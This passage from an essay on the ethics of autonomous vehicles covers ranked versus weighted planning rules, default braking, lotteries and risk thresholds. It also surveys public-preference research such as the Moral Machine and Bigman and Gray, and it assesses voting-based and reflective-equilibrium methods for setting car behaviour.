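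A serious drawback of a strict ranking is that it can impose a large risk to remove a tiny violation of a higher rule. Suppose braking would give the pedestrian a risk of 0.051 instead of 0.30. If the pedestrian rule ranks above the lane rule and nothing protects the passenger, the car still steers into the wall, giving its passenger a 0.22 risk to remove an excess of 0.001. A weighted cost would do this only if w_P were more than a thousand times w_L. Adding a passenger rule at the bottom of the ranking would not help, because the planner would choose the wall before it reached that rule.

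Lower rules also lose most of their influence if the top score varies continuously. If the pedestrian rule had no limit and scored only the pedestrian's risk, the system would choose the wall, which scores 0.02, and the other rules would almost never matter because exact ties are rare. Designers can restore some influence by setting limits, as in the example, or by treating nearly equal scores as ties. If they do the latter, they have to decide how close scores must be to count as tied, which is partly a decision about weights.

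Ranking collisions by fault raises a similar problem. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The car stays in its lane if its rulebook ranks collisions that are its own fault above those that others cause. When they tested this with other vehicles approaching at 1 m/s, the planner chose a different path if the two kinds of collision had equal rank. Like the principles that Gerdes helped to write, this ranking protects people who have not caused the danger. Taken literally, however, it would have a car hit a child who runs into the road rather than be at fault for scraping a parked car. A rule against injuring people, ranked above both kinds of collision, would prevent that.

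Engineers have continued to develop these methods. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies ranked rules written in a formal language for describing how signals such as speed and distance change over time. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) combines rulebooks with slack variables in model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again.

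Combining the two approaches makes sense because large enough weights can imitate a ranking. If the planner measures the pedestrian's excess risk in steps of 0.01, setting w_P to more than 100 times w_L ensures that even the smallest excess adds a larger penalty than leaving the lane. If the ranking has many levels, though, the weights soon differ by factors of millions, which can make the calculation numerically unreliable.

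### Braking by default, or drawing lots

A simpler design gives the machine a default action that its designers chose in advance for when it finds no permitted option. For cars the obvious default is to brake in the lane, which needs little information and is easy for other people to predict. In the street example, this default leads to the same result as ranking the lane rule above the pedestrian rule. But a ranking also lets the car make other adjustments, such as moving half a metre within its lane while braking, which a fixed instruction to brake in a straight line would rule out.

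A moral choice is also easier to overlook in a default than in a ranking. Engineers may describe braking as what the car does when no action meets every constraint, although braking leaves the pedestrian with a 0.30 risk. If they would reject a written rule with that effect, they seem to have little reason to accept a default with the same effect.

A lottery avoids deciding in advance who will bear the risk. Taurek would have tossed a coin between one person and five, and few others would go that far, but lots are a familiar way to choose between equal claims. They can also spread risk more evenly than any single action. Suppose the car in the street example brakes with probability 0.20, steers left with probability 0.445 and steers into the wall with probability 0.355. Before the draw, the cyclist's risk is

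0.445 × 0.20 ≈ 0.089,

and the pedestrian's and the passenger's risks are also about 0.089. The best that any single option can do for the person most at risk is 0.20. The total risk is about 0.267, compared with 0.24 for the wall, so the lottery costs nearly three extra serious injuries in every hundred cases.

Whether this is fairer depends on when we compare people's risks. Everyone has the same chance of injury before the draw, but once the car has drawn "steer left", the cyclist has a 0.20 risk and someone else has very little. The cyclist can also object to being in the lottery, since he was in no danger until the car turned. Other road users would find the car harder to predict, and an investigator could reproduce its choice only if it had recorded the random number. A lottery seems most suitable for real ties, such as the one between H and H2, where the alternative was to rescue nobody.

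### Prohibitions when outcomes are uncertain

All these methods rely on a limit such as 0.05, and whether the rules conflict depends on that number. If the pedestrian's limit were 0.30, braking would satisfy all three rules, although the pedestrian would be no safer. Anyone who thinks that killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden has to say what level of risk the prohibition allows.

A limit of zero would forbid driving altogether. Treating such a death as infinitely bad is no better, because any chance of it would then be infinitely bad too. Braking, steering left and hitting the wall all carry some chance of killing someone, so the car would have no reason to prefer one to another.

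A limit above zero seems more sensible, but the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith identified a difficulty with it in 2006. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may be doing it deliberately, or he may be innocent. Suppose that shooting is permissible if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and that it is 4%. Now add a second skier on another slope, threatening another ten people, who is also innocent with a probability of 4%. Each shot is permissible on its own. But if the two chances are independent, the probability of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is

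1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%,

which is above the limit. The rule then permits each act and forbids doing both.

Suppose a rule permits autonomous cars to perform any manoeuvre with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. If a fleet performs ten billion manoeuvres a year, each just below the limit, about ten people will die each year. Every manoeuvre satisfies the rule, yet the company that releases the software can be almost certain that the software will kill someone. Whether the company has broken an absolute prohibition depends on whether we treat each manoeuvre or the whole release as the action.

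One reply is to limit the risk to each person separately instead of limiting the chance that anybody dies. The presence of a second skier on another slope does not strengthen the first skier's complaint. The limits in the street example take this form, which answers the difficulty for strangers who each face a single risk. But automated cars may pass the same cyclist thousands of times a year, and the small risks to that cyclist add up. The designers would also need a yearly limit on each person's total risk, and no single car could determine how much of it the others had used.

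Any limit on risk also means that a small difference in an estimate can decide whether an action is allowed. If the limit is 0.05, a car may take a path with an estimated risk of 0.049 but not one with a risk of 0.051, though no car can measure risk that precisely. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to compare paths whose outcomes are uncertain. Such methods can handle the probabilities consistently, but somebody still has to choose how much risk each rule allows.

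Anthropic's hard constraints for Claude handle uncertainty differently. They are meant for flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing something they prohibit or thinks this quite likely. In less certain cases, Claude is supposed to weigh the considerations. This keeps a tiny chance of misuse from blocking every question about chemistry, but it leaves the edge of the prohibition vague. A car's planner would need to turn "quite likely" into a number before it could use such a limit.

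### Restricting only the machine's own acts

Because Anthropic's hard constraints restrict only Claude's own conduct, Claude can satisfy all of them at once by refusing. Anthropic also wants Claude to keep to a constraint even when breaking it now would prevent a worse violation later. Otherwise the constraints would conflict again, because Claude would have to weigh committing one violation against preventing others.

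Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* robots could likewise reject a task without breaking a rule. Sermanet and colleagues later added a process that automatically amends written rules to make them more nuanced. This resembles the philosopher Alan Donagan's view that moral rules hold absolutely because each already contains its exceptions. Amendments can remove the conflicts that somebody has foreseen, but the robot still needs either a ranking of its rules or a safe way to do nothing when it meets a conflict that nobody foresaw.

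Physical machines often lack a harmless way to stop. The Waymo that stopped with a wheel on a teenager's foot did what a cautious designer might want in most emergencies, but staying still kept hurting him. A robot lifting a patient out of bed cannot refuse halfway through, because it would have to leave the patient hanging or let go. In both cases, the machine's own earlier action has made stopping harmful. A rule that restricts only what a machine does next would overlook this. Asimov's altered robots had a similar gap in their rules, which let them drop a weight and then decline to catch it.

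The design works better if it also restricts what a machine may start. A lifting robot could be required to check, before it begins, that it can lower the patient safely from any point in the movement. A car could keep its speed low enough to stop within the stretch of road it can see is clear. These are engineering versions of Marcus's second-order principle, and they come close to restoring a null action because the machine can stop safely at every stage. However, the car would have to drive very slowly past parked vans, and a lorry that suddenly crossed into its lane could still leave it with no harmless option.

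## What surveys of dilemma cases measure

Designers who rank or weight a car's rules have to decide whose safety comes first. The Moral Machine is a limited guide to what the public would choose, because its users had to spare one group or the other every time and could not say that a trait should make no difference.

### An option to treat people equally

For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. They asked eight general questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's factors except species. About half of the respondents had to choose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

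Among people who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but among those who could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people, and equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people.

In a second survey, of 843 Americans, the third option was instead that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

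In a third survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided using only structural features, such as the number of people at risk. The other also used personal features, such as age and social status, and 89.9% rejected it. Because that car used several personal features at once, someone who wanted cars to spare children but ignore social status would probably have rejected it too.

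Bigman and Gray make their best argument when they ask what would have happened if the website had made users choose between black and white people. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with racist cars. A tendency in people's choices may be real and measurable without being something they want a machine to copy.

### The word "kill" and the sliders

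Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, the team behind the Moral Machine, replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They pointed out that the first two options in the main survey mention killing and the third does not, which makes the third more attractive. The third option sounds worse if it is reworded to say that the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second survey did mention killing, and on half of the questions the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower.

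The team also argued that users of the website could have ignored age, for instance by always sparing whoever was crossing legally. Such a user would spare the younger group about half the time and add nothing to the effect of age. If 80% of users had done this, the effect could not have been above 0.20, even if everyone else always spared the young, but it was 0.49. Unless the website's users were very unlike Bigman and Gray's respondents, many people must endorse equal treatment as a policy and still favour the young when they have to pick.

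Someone can hold both attitudes, believing that a car should ignore age yet choosing to spare the boy when a picture shows a boy on one side and an old man on the other. The "treat equally" option also doesn't specify what the car should do. It could stay in its lane, save the larger group or choose at random, and people who picked that option might disagree about which.

The team had further evidence that it had not published before. After their 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could set it in the middle to give both the same importance. The page collected settings from 585,531 people. Put beside the other results, they show where the methods agree:

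| Factor | Choices on the website | With an option to treat people equally | Most common slider setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Strong preference for more | Equality was not the most common answer | Favours more |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% chose equality | Favours the young |
| Obeying the law | Strong preference for the lawful | Equality first, then 53.1% for the lawful after rewording | Favours the lawful |
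| Status | Preference for higher status | 84.7% chose equality after rewording | Equal |
| Fitness | Weak preference for the fit | 88.8% chose equality after rewording | Equal |
| Gender | Weak preference for women | 92.6% chose equality after rewording | Equal |

Each slider started at the website's estimate of the user's own preference rather than in the middle, so a user who left it alone appeared to confirm the estimate. The team therefore also reported each slider's settings among just the users who had moved it, and the pattern was much the same. However, only about a third of users had moved the least-used slider. Even users who moved a slider started from a position that reflected choices they had just made, and they may have wanted to seem consistent. Starting every slider in the middle for new respondents would be a better test.

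Evidence from both sides shows that most people do not want gender, fitness or status to count, and Bigman and Gray were right that forced choices could not show this. The team itself concluded that its users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias against people of low status. Age is harder to settle. Even if the rewording cut the equality answer for age by the full 27 points, about 53% would still have chosen it, whereas slider responses favoured the young. The answer about age therefore depends on how people are asked, and neither side has shown which wording comes closer to what people would accept on the road.

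### What an average effect can hide

Bigman and Gray's finding that 87.7% of people would save women and the website's ranking of that preference as seventh of nine can both be right. In Bigman and Gray's question, only gender differed between the groups, so the 87.7% includes everyone who leaned towards women, even slightly. On the website, the car's path and the crossing signals could also differ, and they often outweighed a slight leaning, so the website's figure also depends on how much the leaning changes people's choices.

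The website's figures are average marginal component effects. As the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) makes explicit, such an effect is an average over respondents as well as over the other traits, so it can combine a few strong preferences with many weak ones. In this invented example, most users would rather spare the old, but the effect favours the young:

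| Users | How they choose | Younger group spared | Effect of being younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | By other factors, and for the old when those are balanced | 45% | −0.10 |
| 40% | Always for the young | 100% | +1.00 |
| All | | 67% | +0.34 |

The majority here decide nine choices in ten by other factors, which favour the younger group half the time. In the remaining one, they spare the older group. In a vote only on whether to spare the young or the old, sparing the old would win 60 to 40.

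*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) criticises political scientists who interpret these effects as majority preferences. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the measure as a meaningful way to add up preferences. It compares the effect to the Borda rule, a voting method in which each voter ranks the options and an option scores a point for every option ranked below it. Both reflect the direction and intensity of people's preferences. The effect is therefore useful to a government that wants to know how much anger a rule might cause, since people who care intensely are more likely to protest, but it does not show how many people would vote for the rule.

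The website's data could help separate the two, because a full session includes two dilemmas about age. If three quarters of users always spared the young and the rest never did, each user's two answers would match. If every user spared the young three times in four, the two answers would differ in about 38% of sessions.

The effect also depends on the mix of cases, a point that de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai examine in political surveys. Suppose the gap in favour of the young is 0.60 when everyone is crossing legally and 0.30 when the younger group is crossing against the signal (invented figures). The average gap is 0.45 if the two situations are equally common, but 0.33 if the younger group is crossing illegally in nine out of ten cases, even though respondents' preferences are the same. The website assigns signals at random, so its proportion of illegal crossings does not match the proportion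 on real roads.

Country scores are even easier to misread because the Moral Machine's public results page rescales them, as *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains. On each factor, the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. For sparing more people, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. The audit uses these scores to measure the strength of each country's preference, but Japan's zero only means that it came last of 117 countries. Japan would still score 0 if its users had spared the larger group in two thirds of their choices, as long as every other country's preference was stronger.

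### Whether the cultural differences hold up

Later studies across many countries have mostly used traditional trolley cases in which a person makes the decision. These studies can show whether people in different countries agree about sacrificing one person to save several, but they did not retest how countries differ in the weight people give to a potential victim's age, gender or status.

The largest survey came from the same website. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 visitors' answers to three cases: Thomson's bystander at the switch (Switch), pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley (Footbridge), and Loop. In Loop, the bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five.

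In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge, with averages of 81%, 72% and 51%. Willingness varied widely between countries, especially within Asia. Respondents in the United States were among the most willing in the West, and those in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East, so studies that compare only these countries probably exaggerate the difference between East and West.

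People were also more willing to sacrifice the one in countries where it is easier to form new relationships (the correlation was 0.67 for Switch). Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which is a greater risk where lost friends are hard to replace. This is plausible, but the evidence about trustworthiness came only from Western countries. The sample also had the website's usual bias. About a third of the participants were young men who had been to college.

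Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) provide a more independent check in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. They asked 27,502 people in 45 countries to rate sacrificing one person to save others, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Pushing the victim by hand lowered the rating by 0.85 points in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern countries and 0.59 in Western countries. In Western countries, pushing lowered the rating more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others. The evidence for this was inconclusive in Eastern and Southern countries.

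The main analysis left out 80.6% of participants because Bago and colleagues had planned strict exclusions. More than half of all participants already knew about trolley cases. With those people included, the combined effect of pushing and intention was clear in the South too, but still uncertain in the East.

Bago and colleagues also found no strong link between people's judgments and how individualistic or collectivistic they or their countries were. That counts somewhat against the Moral Machine team's use of individualism to explain differences between countries. However, the Moral Machine team asked about a car with failed brakes that kills somebody either way, while Bago and colleagues asked about a person on a footbridge who kills only if he pushes someone.

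Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, compared English and Chinese participants. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, but the Chinese participants were less willing to flip the switch than the English participants were. Both groups also thought other people would accept the sacrifice more readily than they themselves would make it, and the gap was larger among the Chinese participants.

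So the order of people's preferences seems to be much the same across countries, while their strength varies, which fits the Moral Machine's results. But *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports that direct studies of cultural differences are scarce. One of the few it cites found that indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, had a weaker preference than Canadians for sacrificing one person to save more. The Moral Machine collected its answers through a website about driverless cars, which is unlikely to reach such communities.

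### Chances instead of certain deaths

Jiang and Harvey also varied how badly the train would hurt people. Answers were about the same whether everyone it hit would die or suffer a severe injury with no lasting consequences. But answers do change when researchers vary the chance of harm, which suggests that people aren't just applying a simple rule with little attention to the details.

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people. In the first, an automated car could make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve, and either action might lead to a collision. Participants' answers varied considerably with the probabilities when these were known, and varied less when they were unknown. Overall, people seemed to regard braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected loss. In the second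 experiment, participants judged a car that had already hit somebody. The outcome affected their opinion of the car less if it had stayed in its lane than if it had swerved.

On the Moral Machine, by contrast, the preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine. One likely reason is that the car's brakes had failed, so it gained nothing by staying in its lane. A real car can usually slow down while staying in its lane. The findings of Meder and colleagues are therefore evidence of some public support for the rule that Gerdes and his colleagues propose, at least when the car cannot tell how likely each collision is.

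It is less clear what people would want in the street example, where the car has estimates of everyone's risk. In the experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people were more likely to save pedestrians as the risk to them rose, and that risk generally did not have to be as high as the driver's before people chose to save them. By that standard, most people would steer into the wall, because braking gives the pedestrian a 0.30 risk and the wall gives the passenger 0.22. A preference for braking as the default supports the opposite choice, and no survey has asked people to choose between these two risks.

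*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* studies ordinary traffic instead of emergencies. In December 2021, 1,807 people in Germany each saw a picture of an automated car between two other vehicles and chose where it should drive by moving it left or right in up to 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. It was least likely with the car in the middle.

Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it rather than putting it in the middle. They moved it about two steps for each extra person, or roughly nine steps with five people on one side and one on the other. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash in return for a less deadly one, as the least-harm rule sometimes requires. But they saw the probabilities as coloured bars without numbers, so the survey cannot show how much extra risk they would accept to protect one more person.

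Participants responded in much the same way when they imagined themselves in the automated car. They seem to have understood what this meant, because 92% of the 108 who took part in a follow-up knew that the middle was the safest place for the car. The study contrasts this with the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because that dilemma appeared only when people were asked what they would buy. The German participants were asked where the car should drive, not whether they would buy it. Another survey, *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, likewise found that people judged a self-driving car similarly whether they took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. People may be more generous about small risks than about certain death, but only a study of real or realistic purchases could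 show that the gap between what they endorse and what they would buy has closed.

In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025), Krügel and Uhl extended this research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of a crash against its severity, and they did so in nearly the same way. No country's participants gave cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability would explain. Krügel and Uhl conclude that countries could agree more easily on how cars should distribute risk than on whom the cars should hit.

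This agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants a common international rule, but it concerns probability, severity and vulnerability. The Moral Machine's groups of countries differed most over traits such as age, status and gender. The questions that produced this agreement left those traits out, which may explain some of it.

### Realistic traffic and virtual reality

Virtual reality comes closer to the experience of driving than a diagram of three cars does. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer et al., 2026) summarises earlier virtual reality studies. People in driving simulators who had to hit one of two obstacles generally spared humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and younger people over older ones, as the Moral Machine's users did. Pavements and pedestrian crossings could affect whom they were willing to sacrifice. One study found no significant difference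 in these decisions between written cases, video and virtual reality, although other research suggests that people care more about consequences when they can see the scene.

The Moral Machine's main preferences do not come only from its cartoon-like pictures. But a driver in a simulator who must hit one of two obstacles cannot say that age should not count, and neither can a user of the website. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review from December 2025, argues that realistic settings may give engineers more reliable data. That is true for predicting what drivers do. But for finding out what people think a car should do, a sudden reaction in a simulator may be a worse guide than a considered answer to a written question.

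Cecchini and colleagues studied everyday driving instead, following an earlier argument by Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević for moving beyond trolley cases. Their drivers were human, and nobody's life was at stake. In one story, a parent taking a child to school reaches a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. The parent is either caring or abusive, and the trip ends either safely or in a minor collision. In the first study, 457 professional ethicists read such stories or watched them as video clips, and rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was on a ten-point scale. The table shows how much each feature raised the average rating:

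| Feature | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character rather than bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the traffic rule rather than breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision rather than a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Character had the largest effect on the ethicists' ratings of the videos, and the collision had almost none. In the written stories, the collision had the largest effect, and the ethicists rated drivers who broke the rule more highly than drivers who obeyed it. Cecchini and colleagues had not expected this and have no firm explanation. Ethicists who favoured different moral theories gave similar ratings. In a second study, 146 students watched scenes on a 360-degree screen. All three features affected their ratings in the expected direction, and character again had the largest effect.

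The bad drivers were extreme, including an abusive parent and a man who was violent to a stray dog, so the videos may exaggerate how much character matters. An automated car has no comparable character, although people might see its driving as aggressive or considerate. The reversal over traffic rules is more relevant to cars. People could give a government one answer about a written rule for crossing a solid line, then react the opposite way to a video of a car doing it.

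## Whether public preferences should set the rules

Even if a better survey showed exactly what people want cars to do in dilemma cases, a government would still have to decide how much authority to give the result. It could let public preferences settle the rules, treat them as one consideration among several, or use them only to predict whether people will accept rules justified on other grounds.

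### A vote among models of voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system in which preferences decide. Three of them had also worked on the Moral Machine. They start from the fact that philosophers have argued about ethical principles for centuries without agreeing. If nobody can give a car the correct principles, they suggest, it can still do what society would choose. Millions of people cannot vote in the second before a crash, so the system builds a model of each voter in advance and lets the models vote. It works in four steps:

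1. Collect choices. The team used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine, about 14 each.
2. Learn each voter's weights. A list of 23 numbers, x, describes each outcome: whether the people are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the website's 20 characters, and the total. Each voter has a matching list of weights, β. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score, β·x. The model assumes that a voter prefers outcome X to outcome Z with probability Φ(β·X − β·Z). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. A computer finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.
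3. Summarise. The system averages the weights of all the voters.
4. Decide. In a dilemma case, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

The last step counts as a vote because of a theorem by Noothigattu and colleagues. The summary model gives a probability to every possible ranking of the outcomes, and the system treats each probability as the share of voters who hold that ranking. They proved that the outcome with the highest score then wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option do worse because a voter ranks it higher. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so designers need not argue about which to use. The team also proved that, under two common rules, a winning option still wins when some of the others disappear, which matters because a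 car loses options as it gets closer to a crash.

These guarantees apply to the summary model, and averaging can change the result before the vote takes place. In this invented example, a car can save either two jaywalkers or one pedestrian who is crossing legally:

| | Weight per person saved | Weight on crossing legally | Score for the two minus score for the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
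| Voter 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −3 |
| Average | 1.17 | 1.5 | −0.33 |

If the three voters' modeled choices are counted separately, the first two each choose to save the jaywalkers with probability 84%, and the third almost never does. The jaywalkers get 56% of the vote, so the car saves them. If the voters' weights are averaged instead, the car saves the one pedestrian, because the third voter's large weights dominate the average. Large weights in this model mean that a voter chooses very consistently, which is not quite the same as caring a great deal.

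Such reversals seem to be rare. In 3,000 test cases based on the Moral Machine, Noothigattu and colleagues found that the summary agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. But the test used models of the 1.3 million people, and nobody knows what the people themselves would have chosen. Fourteen answers per person are too few to determine the 23 weights in each model. In a simulation with invented voters who had only ten weights each, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100.

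The team claims only that the system can arguably make "credible decisions" in dilemmas where every technical way out has failed and the law has not settled the matter. It also admits that the list of features is contentious, since it includes gender and profession but omits the probability and severity of harm. In the street example, the system could not distinguish the pedestrian's 0.30 risk from the passenger's 0.22.

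### What a vote can justify

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) objects that data from the Moral Machine website describe what people say they would choose, and that nothing follows from this about what a car ought to do. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, similarly objects that researchers who grade an algorithm by how closely it matches the website's average answers are using survey data as a substitute for moral facts.

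The objection is decisive against that kind of grading but less so against voting. An election result is also just a fact about what people chose, yet the winner ought to take office because citizens have a right to choose their government. Supporters of the voting system need a similar premise, that a car ought to do what the public would choose, to make their argument valid.

However, the premise is hard to defend for a website. Voters in an election know what they are deciding, hear from both sides, and can change their minds a few years later. The Moral Machine's creators built it to study how people make such decisions, and its visitors were not making law. A car that used the 2017 model today would still rely on responses from nine years ago.

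In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the philosopher Etienne says that theories of computational social choice, the field that designs such voting systems, are a great danger to democracies. LaCroix reports that Etienne also argues that people's opinions about dilemma cases may change a lot over time, and that the system relies on what is socially acceptable instead of what is fair. Rigley (2022), in a summary with the same title as Etienne's work, describes the website's recorded judgments as fickle and contradictory.

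Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or ill-informed answers to cancel out. Averaging does cancel random errors, but it does not remove a bias that most people share. If most users look down on homeless people, collecting more answers will only make the estimate of that bias more precise.

Majorities have often been prejudiced. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) cite smaller studies with trolley cases in which many people favoured their compatriots and some discriminated by race, class or disability. They argue that a preference for one's own ethnic group should be given no weight, however strong it is.

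The voting system has some protection against this because the law takes priority over the votes. Under the existing European ban on weighting people by personal features, the system could consider little more than the number of people, the number of animals, and whether the people are passengers or crossing legally. But then the law protects minorities, and the system would still count people's prejudices wherever the law doesn't forbid it.

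### Whether the people most at risk are outvoted

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyze how averaging preferences affects a minority. They imagine two groups, each with a single set of weights that all its members share. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 90° the groups make the same choice in half of all cases, and at 150° in a sixth.

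Let α be the minority's share of the population. The average arrow then lies at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

tan ψ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ),

and the minority gets its way in a fraction ψ/θ of the disputed cases. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes when θ is 90°, but only about 13% when it is 150°. So a minority loses more than its size would suggest, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. Even so, averaging treats the minority better than a separate majority vote on each case, in which it would lose every time.

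These figures assume everybody answers honestly. People who know their answers will set the rules have a reason to exaggerate, and the larger group can always exaggerate enough to cancel out the smaller group's answers. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two groups reach a stable point, where neither can gain by changing its answers alone, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, no such point exists. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, but lobby groups would have one if a government adopted the system.

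One alternative is to pick a person at random and use that person's weights. A minority of 30% would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. But a life-and-death decision would depend on one stranger's views.

The model groups people by their preferences, but a vote on car ethics may be unfair mainly because people face different risks. Someone who crosses a main road in a wheelchair every day has the same vote as someone who drives everywhere, and children have none. Differences in risk need not match differences in preference. On the Moral Machine, older users also favoured sparing the young, so they were not simply outvoted on age. But a 75-year-old who is willing to give up protection cannot give it up on behalf of others that age.

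### Filtering opinion through ethical theory

If public opinion is this unreliable, a government might ignore it and ask philosophers instead. The philosopher John Harris calls the Moral Machine's work "useless" and the idea of using such preferences to decide who dies "outrageous in the extreme". Savulescu and colleagues quote him and reply that no ethical theory has won general acceptance. Philosophers also rely on intuitions, and the wording of a case can sway theirs too. Ignoring the public could replace the tyranny of the majority with a "tyranny of the unusual few".

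Their own proposal adapts reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method for individuals, in which a person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. In the collective version, the public supplies the judgments, and the aim is a policy rather than a complete moral theory.

Researchers first survey the public and screen out answers that depend on wording, passing mood or an unrepresentative sample. Where possible, they also check what people say against how they act. Policymakers and experts then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. They give a preference more weight the more theories support it, and set it aside if all or most of them reject it, however popular it is. The resulting policy must still go through the normal democratic process.

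Savulescu and colleagues try this with utilitarianism, contractualism, and Kantianism. They take contractualism to mean choosing behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Kantianism forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others.

| Factor | Public preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Save more | Save more | Save more | No such trade-offs | Strong claim to shape policy |
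| Age | Save the young | Save the young | Probably save the young if the gap is large | Ignore age | Large gaps may count, after more deliberation |
| Sex | Save women | Ignore sex | Ignore sex | Ignore sex | Reject |
| Disability | Save the non-disabled | Depends on its effect on well-being | Perhaps count only very severe disability | Ignore disability | Needs better evidence |

The filter is most useful for the preference in the disability row. That preference comes from separate studies about whom to rescue, and it may rest on a false belief about what life with a disability is like. People are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. Deliberators can ask whether the belief is true before they count the preference, whereas a vote would count it regardless.

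The method works well for preferences about the victims' sex, where all the theories agree, but Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready way to settle cases where the theories disagree about a popular preference. The result also depends on which theories the deliberators include and how they interpret them. Savulescu and colleagues assume that people behind a veil of ignorance would maximise their chance of survival, which in the street example favours steering into the wall. Leben, who also builds on Rawls, uses maximin, which favours steering towards the cyclist. The German ethics commission's Kantian rules protect uninvolved people, so they seem to exclude that option. The screening may also be too lenient, since it passes the preference for the young even though many people choose equal treatment when a survey offers it.

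Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose human rights as a tie-breaker in their 2025 book on self-driving cars. For example, public opinion and moral theory are both divided on whether a car should consider people's ages, but most legal systems ban age discrimination, so the car should ignore age. Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, reviews the book in *Enter Technico*. He likes the idea but doubts that it adds an independent moral reason, because Kantians already oppose such discrimination. He also notes that human rights may rule out some policies without settling which of the remaining ones to choose. Still, a tie-breaker that most governments have already accepted in treaties is easier to defend in public than a panel's preferred theory.

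The collective method can also include citizens' juries, small representative groups that discuss a question in depth before experts make a recommendation. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare this method with referendums on health care and find that referendums often give coarse answers that miss people's reasons. A jury on autonomous cars could learn that people want to spare children because children cannot judge traffic, a reason that supports slowing down near schools more than steering towards adults.

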